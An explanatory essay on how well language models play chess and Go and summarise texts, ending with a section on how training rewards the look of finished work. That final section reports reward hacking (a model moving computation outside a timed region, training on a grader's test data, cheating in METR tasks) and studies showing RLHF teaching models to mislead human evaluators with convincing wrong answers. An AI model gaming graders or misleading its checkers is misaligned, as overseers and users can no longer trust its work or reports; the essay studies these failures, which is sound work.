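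Puzzles test single moves in unfamiliar positions. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 positions, each with one best move according to the engine Stockfish. The positions come from games whose first six moves were played at random, so they are unlikely to appear in any collection. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five human players tried 20 puzzles each, usually taking several minutes per puzzle. The best two each solved 75%, and the others solved 50%, 47% and 40%. The puzzles given to the human players were slightly harder than the full set, as models score 5.4 points lower on them.

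Some of the early model failures were unrelated to chess. An outside audit found that several Claude configurations often reached their text limit without submitting a move. In October 2026, Epoch released a second version, which asks models that reach the limit for an immediate answer.

### Illegal moves today

On chessbenchllm's list, 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's moves and 98.2% of Claude Fable 5.2's were legal at the first attempt. Because a game has many moves, even a low error rate can lead to illegal attempts in many games. If errors were independent, GPT-6 Astra would get through 40 moves without an illegal attempt in about 82% of games, and Claude Fable 5.2 in about 48%.

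Errors are not independent, though. In Game Arena, models got up to three more tries after an invalid move, without being told what was wrong. The best Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 such retries per game, while the weakest often needed more than ten. In games with many retries, only 10–20% of the retries came in the first half. One common error was ignoring a check, which the rules require a player to deal with immediately.

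One good result proves little. In March 2026, chessbenchllm recorded two games on the same day between Claude Opus 4.6 and opponents that chose their moves at random. Claude won one by checkmate in 19 moves and forfeited the other after making two illegal moves.

ChessBench, a different project with a similar name, calculates a score it calls coherence by multiplying the share of moves that are legal by the share of games with no illegal move. According to *ChessBench* (2026), a summary from July, GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, at 0.915. Neither share can exceed 1, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764, so at most 23.6% of its games contained one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, the 1149 mentioned above, but ranked third for coherence, while GPT-5.4 ranked fourth for rating.

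According to the summary, language models play badly because they have no adequate internal picture of the board. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. This suggests that working out the legal moves was a large part of the difficulty. But 27% of the moves were still illegal, even though a model without an adequate picture of the board could have copied a move from the list. Some of the failures must therefore have another cause, perhaps the required answer format.

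The summary is also second-hand, since Claude wrote it for a blogger, jonathan. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) reports that Claude first disputed the conclusion and accepted it only under pressure. Claude's agreement therefore gives the conclusion no support beyond the figures.

### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

Counting illegal moves in ordinary games shows how often a model fails against ordinary opponents. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) ask the stricter question of whether a model can ever be made to break the rules.

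They call a model sound if it never produces an output that the rules forbid. Let s be any legal sequence of moves, W(s) the set of legal next moves, and m(s) the move the model chooses. The model is sound if m(s) belongs to W(s) for every s that leaves at least one legal move. One illegal move is enough to disprove soundness, but testing can't prove it because nobody can try every sequence.

Balogh and Jelasity therefore built an opponent that searches for such sequences. It plays White and does the following at each turn:

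1. It lists its own legal moves.
2. For each of them, it looks up the probabilities the model would give to its possible replies, and notes the most probable illegal one.
3. It plays the move for which that illegal reply has the highest probability.
4. The model replies with the move it considers most probable. If the move is illegal, the attack has succeeded. If not, the game goes on.

In symbols, the opponent chooses the legal move a that maximises

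max M(b | s, a), taken over all replies b that are not in W(s, a),

where M is the probability the model assigns. The opponent makes no attempt to win and never breaks a rule itself.

The researchers trained 24 models on chess moves alone, using six collections of games and four training methods. Each model has 86 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a chatbot has. Those trained on the largest collections looked excellent by the usual measure, making legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on games held back from training. The researchers ran each attack from 1,000 beginnings, each consisting of the first ten moves of a game from the model's own training data.

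None of the 24 models was sound. One of them, trained in the ordinary way on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the moves the model expected. It did so in 67% of games against random moves and 97% against the searching opponent. The searching opponent induced an illegal move in at least 97% of games against all 12 models trained on random games.

A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much more robust, failing in just under 40% of games. But when each side first made 30 random legal moves, the model failed in 86%. Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is that a model trained on good play steers games back towards familiar positions, where it rarely has to apply the rules to anything new.

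*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) reports a milder version of the same weakness in models trained to report the board rather than to play. Given the moves so far, a model had to state the exact position, including details such as castling rights. The largest models were wrong on at most one position in 2,000 in human games, but on between one in 100 and one in 30 in random legal games of the same length. That accuracy still shows that they had learned most of the rules, not just common positions. In longer random games, the best model got only about 80% of positions right.

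### A correct board that does not guide the move

A model might make illegal moves because it has lost track of the pieces. To test this, Balogh and Jelasity used a probe, a simple program trained to identify the piece on each square from the model's internal activity. If the model's moves depended on the board that the probe reads, causing errors in the probe's reading should also cause illegal moves.

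An opponent that chose moves to maximise the probe's errors provoked an illegal reply in 54% of games against the model trained on ten million random games, fewer than the 67% provoked by random moves. When this attack succeeded against models trained on the largest collections, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe read out. Most of the illegal moves were therefore illegal on the probe's board too, so errors in that board don't explain why the models played them.

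The researchers also calculated which small changes in a model's internal activity would improve the probe's reading and which would improve the predicted move. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so improving the reading would barely improve the move, and vice versa. They conclude that in most of the models, the board the probe reads has no causal role in choosing the move.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The researchers did not test it directly by altering the internal board and checking whether the move changed. Their probe also reads only the network's last layer, so it would miss any picture of the board that the model could be using in an earlier layer. Other researchers have argued that the internal board does influence the moves in models of the board game Othello. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a readable board inside a model as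 proof that the model uses it to choose moves.

The success rates also don't apply to chatbots, because a reasoning model can write out the position and check a move before submitting it, which these small models cannot do. The experiment shows that a model can make legal moves more than 99.7% of the time and still fail in nearly every game against certain opponents. Nobody can tell from such a rate alone whether a larger model has the same weakness.

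### Which part of Queen plays the chess?

Queen plays chess far better than ordinary language models and, unlike chess engines, explains its moves in words. It combines an existing network from the Leela family, which plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching ahead, with SmolLM3, a small general language model with little or no chess training. Bhaskar and colleagues added connecting layers that let the language model draw on Leela's internal description of the 64 squares while it writes.

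Training had three stages. In the first, the system learned to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a given file or which would attack a square several moves later. This stage changed only the connecting layers and some new vocabulary. In the second, the system learned from about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought its rating to 1782. The third stage had seven rounds. In each, the system analysed the positions after its most promising moves, another language model merged these analyses into one explanation, and the system trained on the result. Stockfish filtered out bad lines and sometimes supplied a better move. The rating rose to 2697 over these rounds, with one dip.

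To find out what each part contributed, the researchers ran ablations, in which they removed a part and measured what was lost. They used the early version rated 1782 because repeating all seven rounds would have been expensive. One ablation replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces and their squares, which contains the same information about the position. The share of tactical puzzles in which the first move was not a serious mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. The published rating for this ablation is 514, with the same asterisk as another model that lost all 32 of its games. Losing every game sets no lower limit on a rating, so the 514 is best read as meaning that this version also lost every game.

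The early version needed both Leela and the question-and-answer training that connected it to the language model. The other ablation kept Leela but left out that training, and it did just as badly, scoring 514 again and getting 1.3% on the puzzles. Without the training, the language model could not use Leela's knowledge.

The ablation is also weak evidence about language models in general. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has no chess network attached, reached 2071 in the same tests. The language model that failed was small, had to learn chess from a written board and a few thousand explanations, and did not get the seven later rounds in which it might have improved.

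Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to rule out that Queen copies Leela's preferred move and then makes up a reason for it. They selected 1,000 positions with at least five moves that were nearly as good as the best one. Queen chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of the positions, including 39.1% where its choice was still among Leela's top five and 14.7% where it was not.

So Queen does not always copy Leela's first choice. The test does not show that Queen's strength is independent of Leela, because the researchers picked positions in which the choice hardly matters. Two players with the same knowledge could easily choose different moves there, and so could a player and a slightly flawed copy of it. Positions with only one good move would be more informative, especially those where Leela misses it and Queen finds it. The test also does not show whether Queen's explanation gives the real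 reason for the move, since a system can choose a move independently and still invent its reasons afterwards.

Someone who only wants a strong move does not need to care which part found it. It matters to anyone who wants to use the method in another subject, because the method requires an expert network for that subject, and few subjects have one as good as Leela is at chess.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

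The failures so far come from systems that are weaker than the best humans or that sometimes break the rules. KataGo, a leading program for the board game Go, plays at a superhuman level and makes only legal moves, yet it can still be beaten consistently. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to defeat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

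The attacking program was not good at Go in general. It mainly won by letting KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounding the ring KataGo had formed. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions built to show the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same encirclement.

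KataGo's rating correctly predicted its results against opponents who try to play good Go. Such opponents almost never build the position that KataGo misjudges, so millions of ordinary games did not reveal this weakness.

### What the failures cost

In a casual game, an illegal move is a small nuisance. The software can reject it and ask for another, or prevent it by offering the model only legal moves. Weak moves are harder to fix, because the player wanted an opponent of a certain standard. A cheap chess engine set to the right level is usually the better choice, unless the player also wants conversation.

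A hidden weakness like KataGo's doesn't affect a casual player, since nobody is looking for it. It would be a serious problem in a contest with money at stake, where an opponent has every reason to search for it and, once they find it, can exploit it in every game.

A student is worse off, because they want an explanation and often can't judge it. In Bhaskar and colleagues' tests on ordinary positions, the first move Queen suggested avoided serious mistakes 97.1% of the time, but the whole line of play it gave in support was free of them only 66.6% of the time. A student who studies these lines will therefore learn something false about one time in three, even though playing the suggested move will usually work well.

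Good writing does not help the student notice the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5. For fluency, it gave 4.94 to C1-4B, the small model that had lost all 32 games, and 4.45 to Queen. For correct use of chess ideas, such as forks and pins, it gave Queen only 2.76 and itself 3.61. A model may grade its own work generously, but this would not explain the high fluency score it gave the weakest player.

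An analyst preparing for a tournament can use Stockfish to check each of a model's suggested lines in seconds. The engine will catch bad moves, so the model's errors mostly waste time. But if the model gives a wrong reason for a good move, such as a plan the position does not support, the engine will not catch it, and the analyst will notice only if they already understand the position.

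## Summarising: what is kept, dropped and invented

An engine can check a chess move in seconds, but nothing comparable exists for summaries. An essay has many good summaries, and the best one depends on who will read it and why. Still, the task has parts that a person or a system can get right or wrong. Someone who summarises an essay has to:

1. find the main claim, which may come anywhere in the essay;
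2. rank everything else by how much it supports that claim;
3. drop what supports it little or not at all;
4. combine the rest into shorter statements, often from distant parts of the essay;
5. keep the claim's scope and certainty, so that "may" does not become "does" and a result about 40 patients does not become a result about patients in general.

Here is an invented paragraph to try this on:

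> Many towns have lengthened their library hours to attract visitors. Longer hours are popular with residents, and most library staff support them. Last year Harnwick kept its central library open until nine on weekdays, at a cost of £80,000, and visits rose by 4%. Almost all the extra visits came in the six weeks before school exams. For the rest of the year the building was nearly empty after seven. On this evidence, which covers one library and one year, Harnwick would probably do better to open late only before exams and spend the savings on its branch libraries.

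The main claim is the recommendation at the end. Its best support is the timing of the extra visits. The popularity of longer hours takes up a whole sentence but does nothing for the claim. A sound summary would be:

> Harnwick should probably open its central library late only before school exams and spend the savings on its branches, because late opening brought in few extra visitors at other times. The evidence comes from one library over one year.

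This one reads just as well but misses the point:

> Many towns are extending their library hours, a change that residents and most staff support. When Harnwick kept its central library open until nine on weekdays, visits rose by 4%, mostly before school exams. The longer hours cost £80,000.

Every statement in the summary agrees with the paragraph. But someone who read only the summary would think the author mildly favours late opening, when the author wants to end most of it.

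The fault here is an omission, because the summary leaves out something its reader needed. A summary can also overstate a claim, giving it more scope or certainty than the source does, as in "Late opening attracts visitors only before exams". Or it can invent something, such as "The council has voted to end late opening". Researchers usually call inventions hallucinations or fabrications. The categories overlap. For example, dropping the words "one library and one year" is an omission that produces an overstatement.

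### Does ChatGPT summarise or only shorten?

Gerben Wierda, a Dutch IT architect, argued in *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind* (2024) that ChatGPT shortens texts rather than summarising them. His main example was a long paper on pensions. ChatGPT's summary covered the paper's subject in fluent general terms but left out its central proposal.

Wierda's explanation is that summarising requires understanding what a text is for. If 35 sentences lead up to a conclusion in the 36th, a good summary has to include that conclusion, but a system that only shortens text will favour the 35 because there are more of them. He also thinks that when a subject is common in the training data, a summary may contain what the model learned about the subject in training instead of what the paper proposes.

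A single failure does not show whether ChatGPT summarised a paper badly or only shortened it. A tired student may also miss a paper's proposal, and a teacher would still call the result a summary, though a bad one. However, a system that only shortens should be more likely to keep a point the more space it takes up, whereas one that summarises should select points by their role in the argument.

A tester could therefore add background to an essay without changing its argument, or reverse only its conclusion. Suppose the library paragraph ended by recommending that Harnwick keep its late evenings all year. The sound summary would then need rewriting, while the one that misses the point could stay the same. News stories would be a poor test because they usually put the main point first and repeat it, so shortening one gives much the same result as summarising it.

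The design of a language model allows one sentence to count for more than 35 others, because attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one, sets its weights according to content. Researchers have to measure whether trained models do give the key sentence enough weight.

The most relevant evidence on recent models gives Wierda some support. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources were Chinese fiction, research papers, sets of news articles, videos of academic talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. The models' summaries followed the order of the source more closely than the human ones and were longer relative to the source. Both results are what one would expect from a system that tends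 to shorten a text rather than summarise it.

Three paid raters judged each summary without knowing who or what had written it. Depending on the model, they ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On scales from 1 to 5, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. Summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. When the researchers repeated the comparison with newly written human summaries, which no model could have seen in training, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew.

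*Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark in which models turn research papers into policy briefs, reports a failure much like the one with the pension paper. Leading models sometimes reduced complicated findings to vague statements of the topic, or used stock policy phrases instead of evidence from the papers.

So newer models still show the weakness Wierda noticed. But a gap of half a point or less on a five-point scale would be surprisingly small if the models were not summarising at all. The results fit better with a system that responds to a point's role in the argument, but does so less reliably than a good human writer and gives too much weight to whatever takes up the most space. Neither study varied the space given to the main claim while holding the argument fixed, so neither tests Wierda's explanation directly. For users, his example is most useful as a warning about long texts on familiar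 subjects that make an unusual proposal only once.

### Conclusions that grow

A summary can keep the main claim but misstate it by making it too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this error in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles.

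They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a number or limit ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. After a plain request to summarise them, LLaMA 3.3 included one in 89 of its 100 summaries.

The table shows this increase for six of the models, both with a plain request and with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

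| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

The widely reported figure of 73% is therefore the worst result for the worst model. Asking for accuracy made every model in the table worse except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to overgeneralise more, but not all did. With a plain request, LLaMA rose from 31 points to 69 between versions, while ChatGPT-4.5 scored 21, lower than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

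One example concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract concluded that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added a judgement about safety, which could mislead a doctor.

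Other cases are much milder. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Many readers would not call this an error, and cases like it may make up a large part of the total. In the breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that broadened a conclusion equals the number that changed past tense to present for every model and prompt. Either most of the summaries were classified by tense, or the table contains an error. In both cases, the percentages better reflect how often models loosen their wording than how often they mislead.

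Peters and Chin-Yee compared the same articles with 100 human summaries of them from NEJM Journal Watch, in which doctors report new research to other doctors, and found no significant difference in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the doctors'. University press offices might have done worse than the doctors, since they have more reason to exaggerate.

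Newer models have since replaced all ten. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), found that models including ChatGPT-5 rated broad scientific claims more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred such wording for reporting science, while the people surveyed did not. This is a reason to expect the habit to continue, though rating a sentence is a different task from writing a summary.

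A summary can also overstate a paper while being faithful to the part the model read. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had a language model judge how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model judged the result to be stated more strongly when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, where researchers usually put their reservations. The study used one model and a few journals from one publisher. But assistants often have only the abstract to work from, because many papers are behind a paywall.

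Inventions seem to be rarer than overstatements when a model has the whole text. For *SciZoom* (2026), two specialists checked 223 statements that a model had written about the contributions of 50 research papers. The papers fully supported 91.7% of the statements and partly supported the rest. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found no inventions or distortions when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers about cancer research papers. But compared with the experts' answers, Gemini's had 68 omissions and 51 additions. The papers supported all the additions, so the model and the experts partly disagreed about what was worth including.

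### News

Questions about the news are harder, because the assistant has to find the sources as well as condense them. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, from AIB, a trade association of international broadcasters, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common was missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, which affected 31% of answers.

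According to the EBU (2025) press release, 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems of some kind, mostly because of poor sourcing. The 45% is therefore not the share of answers that were false, because a correct answer that credits the wrong broadcaster also counts towards it. That error matters to broadcasters but less to someone who only wants to know what happened.

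The full EBU report says that results had improved since an earlier BBC study, but that the two studies are not directly comparable. The assistants now run on newer models, so the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to today's rates. They do show that an assistant that condenses sources well can still fail at finding and crediting them.

### Doctors' summaries and models' summaries

Medicine has the best comparisons with human work, because doctors often write summaries and other doctors can judge them. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), ten physicians compared summaries by medical experts with summaries by models adapted to each task. They judged the best models' summaries better than the experts' in 36% of cases, equally good in 45%, and worse in 19%.

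*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in a Dutch hospital. A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen now. GPT-4o wrote one for each of 292 patients from the hospital's records, and nobody edited them. Two clinicians then rated each one alongside the physician's version without knowing which was which.

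The model's and the physician's summaries both had a median total of 14 out of 15. The model's were less complete (4.5 against 5) but more concise (5 against 4.5), with no significant difference in correctness. Adding the scores lets brevity make up for missing content, but being short doesn't make a letter that leaves out a drug any safer. Despite the equal totals, both clinicians said they would trust the physician's summary in routine care in 95.5% of cases, compared with 85.3% for the model's.

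The same thing happened with newer models in a Chinese emergency department. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, had GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 write the senior doctor's first record for 256 poisoning patients from earlier notes. The record includes a diagnosis and a treatment plan, so the task goes beyond summarising. Three senior physicians, who did not know who wrote each record, rated DeepSeek's records highest, with an average of 24.14 out of 25, compared with 23.86 for the hospital's own doctors and 23.30 for GPT-5.1.

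The doctors made the fewest errors, averaging 1.38 per record, compared with 2.31 for GPT-5.1 and 2.56 for DeepSeek. Most of the gap came from omissions, which averaged 0.68 per record for the doctors, 1.45 for GPT-5.1 and 1.62 for DeepSeek. The records rated highest for quality therefore also left out the most. Both models omitted changes in vital signs and important findings from abdominal examinations.

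The doctors invented things about as often as the models did, roughly once in every four records. One doctor recorded blood pressure drugs that the patient had never been given. The study's figures on harm are less reliable. It reports that seriously harmful errors were significantly more common in the models' records, but only 15 records contained such errors (eight by DeepSeek, five by GPT-5.1 and two by doctors), and the standard test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.16, well short of significance. It also reports no significant difference in average harm, although its own averages and spreads imply a clear one.

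Human notes look even worse by a stricter standard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 notes that clinicians wrote about recorded practice consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy with the recording in every note. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies each in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one. More than half of the discrepancies in the British notes were missing facts. But the audit counted any fact missing from the note, and a good short note leaves some out on purpose. Fox, Markham and colleagues also sell tools for evaluating AI.

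A companion study by the same team put 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. It confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The 31.3% figure comes from a different method than the audit of the clinicians' notes used, so it doesn't show that the scribes did better than the clinicians.

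Differences in how studies count errors explain much of the disagreement in this field. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, cite omission rates from 3% to 47% and hallucination rates from 1% to 42% in earlier work on medical summaries. Some studies count sentences with errors, while others count whole documents with at least one error, which gives higher figures. Results also depend on which human summaries the models are compared with. Liu and colleagues used summaries that people had prepared for publication or research, whereas busy doctors often write discharge letters at the end of a shift.

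### Why a missing point is harder to notice

Omissions are the most common failure in several kinds of medical summary. In three human audits of AI scribes that Fox and colleagues cite, they made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. They are also the hardest to catch, because the summary contains nothing to make a reader suspicious. A reader who doubts an invented statement can look for its basis in the source. To find an omission, the reader has to go through the source, decide what matters in it, and look for each point in the summary.

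An overstatement is easier to catch than an omission but harder to catch than an invention. The reader can check the sentence against the source, but will find a passage it is based on, and has to notice that the summary left out a dose, a date or a "may".

Language models have the same difficulty when they check summaries. Fox and colleagues altered copies of complete consultation notes, removing a fact from some and adding or changing one in others. They tested whether a model, given the consultation transcript, would score the altered note below the original. Across eight checker setups, it did so 79–94% of the time for added or changed facts but only 50–63% for missing ones, where guessing would give 50%.

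The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note than when they answered an open question such as "is anything missing?". Even so, the best method caught only 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap outside medicine, with older and smaller models. The models checked lists of answers in which researchers had planted wrong entries or deleted right ones. The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest model restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions per complete list.

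People do better, but they still miss many omissions. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians checked medical summaries against the source text, with instructions to mark what was missing. They found 50.4% of the omissions, despite spending more than 11 minutes on each review. When software highlighted source sentences that the summary had probably left out, the clinicians' own marks and the highlights together covered 79%, and the reviews took the same time. The study used GPT-5 to determine which omissions counted, and even clinicians partly disagree about what is important, so some of the "missed" omissions were probably details the reviewers thought could be left out.

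In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) instead base importance on doctors' past practice. Their software uses summaries written before language models were common to learn which sentences in a patient's record clinicians tend to include, and it flags any such sentence that a new summary lacks. It will also learn to overlook what those clinicians habitually left out. It costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

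Fox and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, it had 20 physicians and 18 messages, only four of which contained errors. A patient's message is also short, so a doctor can keep all of it in mind while reading the reply. Omissions probably become harder to catch as the source gets longer, and they are hardest to catch for someone who doesn't have the source.

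### Deciding what to read and replacing the reading

An imperfect summary can still be very useful for deciding what to read. Suppose a researcher has 100 new papers, of which ten matter to her, and each takes an hour to read. She first spends two minutes reading a summary of each. Based on the summaries, she reads 18 papers in full, including nine of the ten that matter. She spends a little over 21 hours instead of 100 and misses one paper that matters.

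In this use, inventions and overstatements do limited damage. They may send her to a dull paper, but she finds that out by reading it. An omission can make her skip a paper and never learn of the mistake. Missing one paper in ten is reasonable when the aim is to keep up with a field, but unacceptable in a review meant to collect every report of a drug's side effects.

When people read a summary instead of the source, nothing later corrects its errors. A family doctor usually acts on a discharge letter without reading the hospital's records, so a drug missing from the letter may be missing from the patient's treatment. Average quality is a poor measure of this risk. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a trial of an AI scribe in the summer of 2024, in which physicians assessed 356 of its draft notes. They typically changed only 9% of the text. Yet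 *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a later review, reports that 18% of the notes had omissions, 11.5% had hallucinations, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

Those physicians had been in the room, so they could check the notes against their own memory. The same draft is much less useful to a colleague who never met the patient. Likewise, someone who attended a meeting can safely use rough AI-written minutes as a reminder, but someone who missed it cannot tell what the minutes leave out.

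A reader who has the source but no time to read all of it can ask about particular points, as the automated checkers did with better results. Asking "What does the author propose, and in which passage?" gives the reader a passage to look up, which a general summary does not. With Wierda's pension paper, that question would either have brought out the central proposal or produced an answer he could check in a minute. This method only works for points the reader thinks to ask about, so the reader could still miss a surprising finding in the middle of the paper.

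## How training rewards the look of finished work

A grader who overlooks an omission will give a summary a better grade than it deserves. Developers train language models on such grades, so what graders miss can shape how a model does its work.

### From a grade to a habit

Reinforcement learning, the training that usually follows text prediction, works roughly as follows:

1. The model attempts a task several times. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random.
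2. A grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, a program such as a set of software tests, or a second model trained to predict what people would approve of.
3. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely.
4. The cycle repeats with new tasks.

Graders can score only what they can see. If wrong work that looks right gets the same score as correct work, training reinforces both equally. If work that only looks right is also easier to produce, the model will increasingly produce it.

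Suppose a model has two habits when it summarises long reports. With the careful habit, 80% of its summaries are right, and it admits the gap when one is incomplete. With the polished habit, only 60% are right, but all of them look complete. A hurried grader accepts every right summary, rejects any that admits a gap, and accepts three quarters of the wrong ones that look complete. The careful habit then wins approval 80% of the time, and the polished habit wins it

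0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 90% of the time.

Suppose the model starts by using each habit half the time. Each round of training multiplies a habit's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The odds of using the polished habit grow by a factor of 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 per round, so the model uses it about 76% of the time after ten rounds and 99% after forty. By then approval has risen from 85% to 90%, while the share of correct summaries has fallen from 70% to 60%. A developer who watches only the approval rate will think the model is improving.

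The example simplifies real training, which does not choose between two labelled habits, but it shows how much the result depends on the grader. If the grader accepted only a quarter of the polished failures, the polished habit would be approved 70% of the time, and the same training would eliminate it. The result reverses once the grader accepts more than half of them. This can happen without the model knowing or intending it.

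A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting how the score is measured, without really doing the task. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives two examples. In one, the model had to make a training program run faster. It found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the computation there, so the timed part only had to look up the result. In the other, it found the data the grader would use to test a forecasting program and trained the program on that data.

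Reward hacking can make a model's capability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

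### Training on human approval

In these examples the grader was a program, and anyone who read the code could see the trick. A more worrying possibility is that training also teaches a model to get past the people who check its work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small models of the time. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a model on people's approval.

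Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores. R* is 1 if an output is correct, and R^human is 1 if a person with limited time judges it correct. Asking people about every attempt would cost too much, so the training software uses an automatic substitute, R^train. They predicted that training would raise both R^train and R^human but leave R* much the same.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In one version of the task, the training reward, R^train, came from a grader model trained on people's judgements of such arguments. In the other, it came from a general grader model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models.

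The other task was to write short programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. A pilot study had found that human evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question. The ten programming students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

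| Task and grader used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised grader | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general grader | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the specialised grader, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, the figures in the first row imply that in every 100 answers, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong ones and about 5 fewer right ones, so they had not simply become more lenient.

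Before training, flaws in the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot. One argument started in favor of answer A and ended in favor of answer B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one example, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%, but only the later one passed every test the evaluator wrote.

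Wen and colleagues also trained models on R*. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. The flawed grade is therefore a more likely cause of the problem than reinforcement learning itself.

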